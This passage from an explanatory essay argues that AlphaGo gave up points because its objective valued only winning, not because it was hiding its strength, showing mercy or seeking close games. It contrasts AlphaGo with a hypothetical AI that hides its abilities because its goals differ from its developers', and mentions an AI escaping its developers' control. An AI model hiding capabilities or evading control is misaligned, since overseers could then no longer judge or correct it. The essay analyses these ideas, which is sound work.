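Go makes this possible because its rules are fixed and every game ends. AlphaGo's calculations also leave out many uncertainties that could matter in reality, such as whether the person placing its stones will misplace one. Bostrom's agent can assign some probability to its own checks being wrong, and it has no set stopping point. In a game of Go, AlphaGo has a short time horizon and a goal that takes few resources to fulfil, two conditions that *Superintelligence 12* suggests would make large investments in resources less worthwhile.

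*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. It compares these preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat. On this view, the danger arises when the AI can best get what it wants by escaping its developers' control. The proposal depends on the AI accepting that it has enough, which Bostrom's agent never quite does.

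### Hidden strength, mercy and close games

The points AlphaGo gave up went to its opponent, so it could look as if the program was choosing to hold back. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes a remark in *Nature* that AlphaGo "seems to be holding back its power". The next sentence in *Nature* correctly attributes this to the program's objective.

Yudkowsky considered whether AlphaGo was hiding its strength and concluded that this "isn't deliberate… probably". AlphaGo had trained against itself, and the version DeepMind described in print predicted its opponent's moves as if the opponent were another AlphaGo. It probably had no model of humans. He contrasted AlphaGo with an AI that notices its goals differ from its programmers' and has a reason to hide its abilities.

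There are stronger reasons to reject the idea that AlphaGo was hiding its strength. Hiding it would help only if AlphaGo gained something later from being underestimated, but its reward covered a single game, and its networks received information about the board, not about the audience or the next match. It also played slack moves in games against itself, where there was no other player to deceive.

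AlphaGo also gave up points in self-play, where there was no human to spare, which is further evidence against mercy as the explanation. Its objective gave no value to the opponent's score or feelings. AlphaGo had a strong reason to stop giving points away when its lead was small enough for another lost point to matter, but that is when a merciful player could have helped its opponent most.

AlphaGo did not aim for close games either. Its reward was the same for every win, and its Master version won by more than the minimum margin in most of its online games that were played to a final count.

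We could not rule out these explanations from the moves alone, because a player hiding its strength could make exactly the same moves. With AlphaGo we can be more confident because DeepMind published the reward, the networks' inputs and the way the search chose a move. Lee could judge only from the board. Yudkowsky thought the games were still a useful, if accidental, illustration of how someone facing a much stronger opponent may not realise they are losing until the end.
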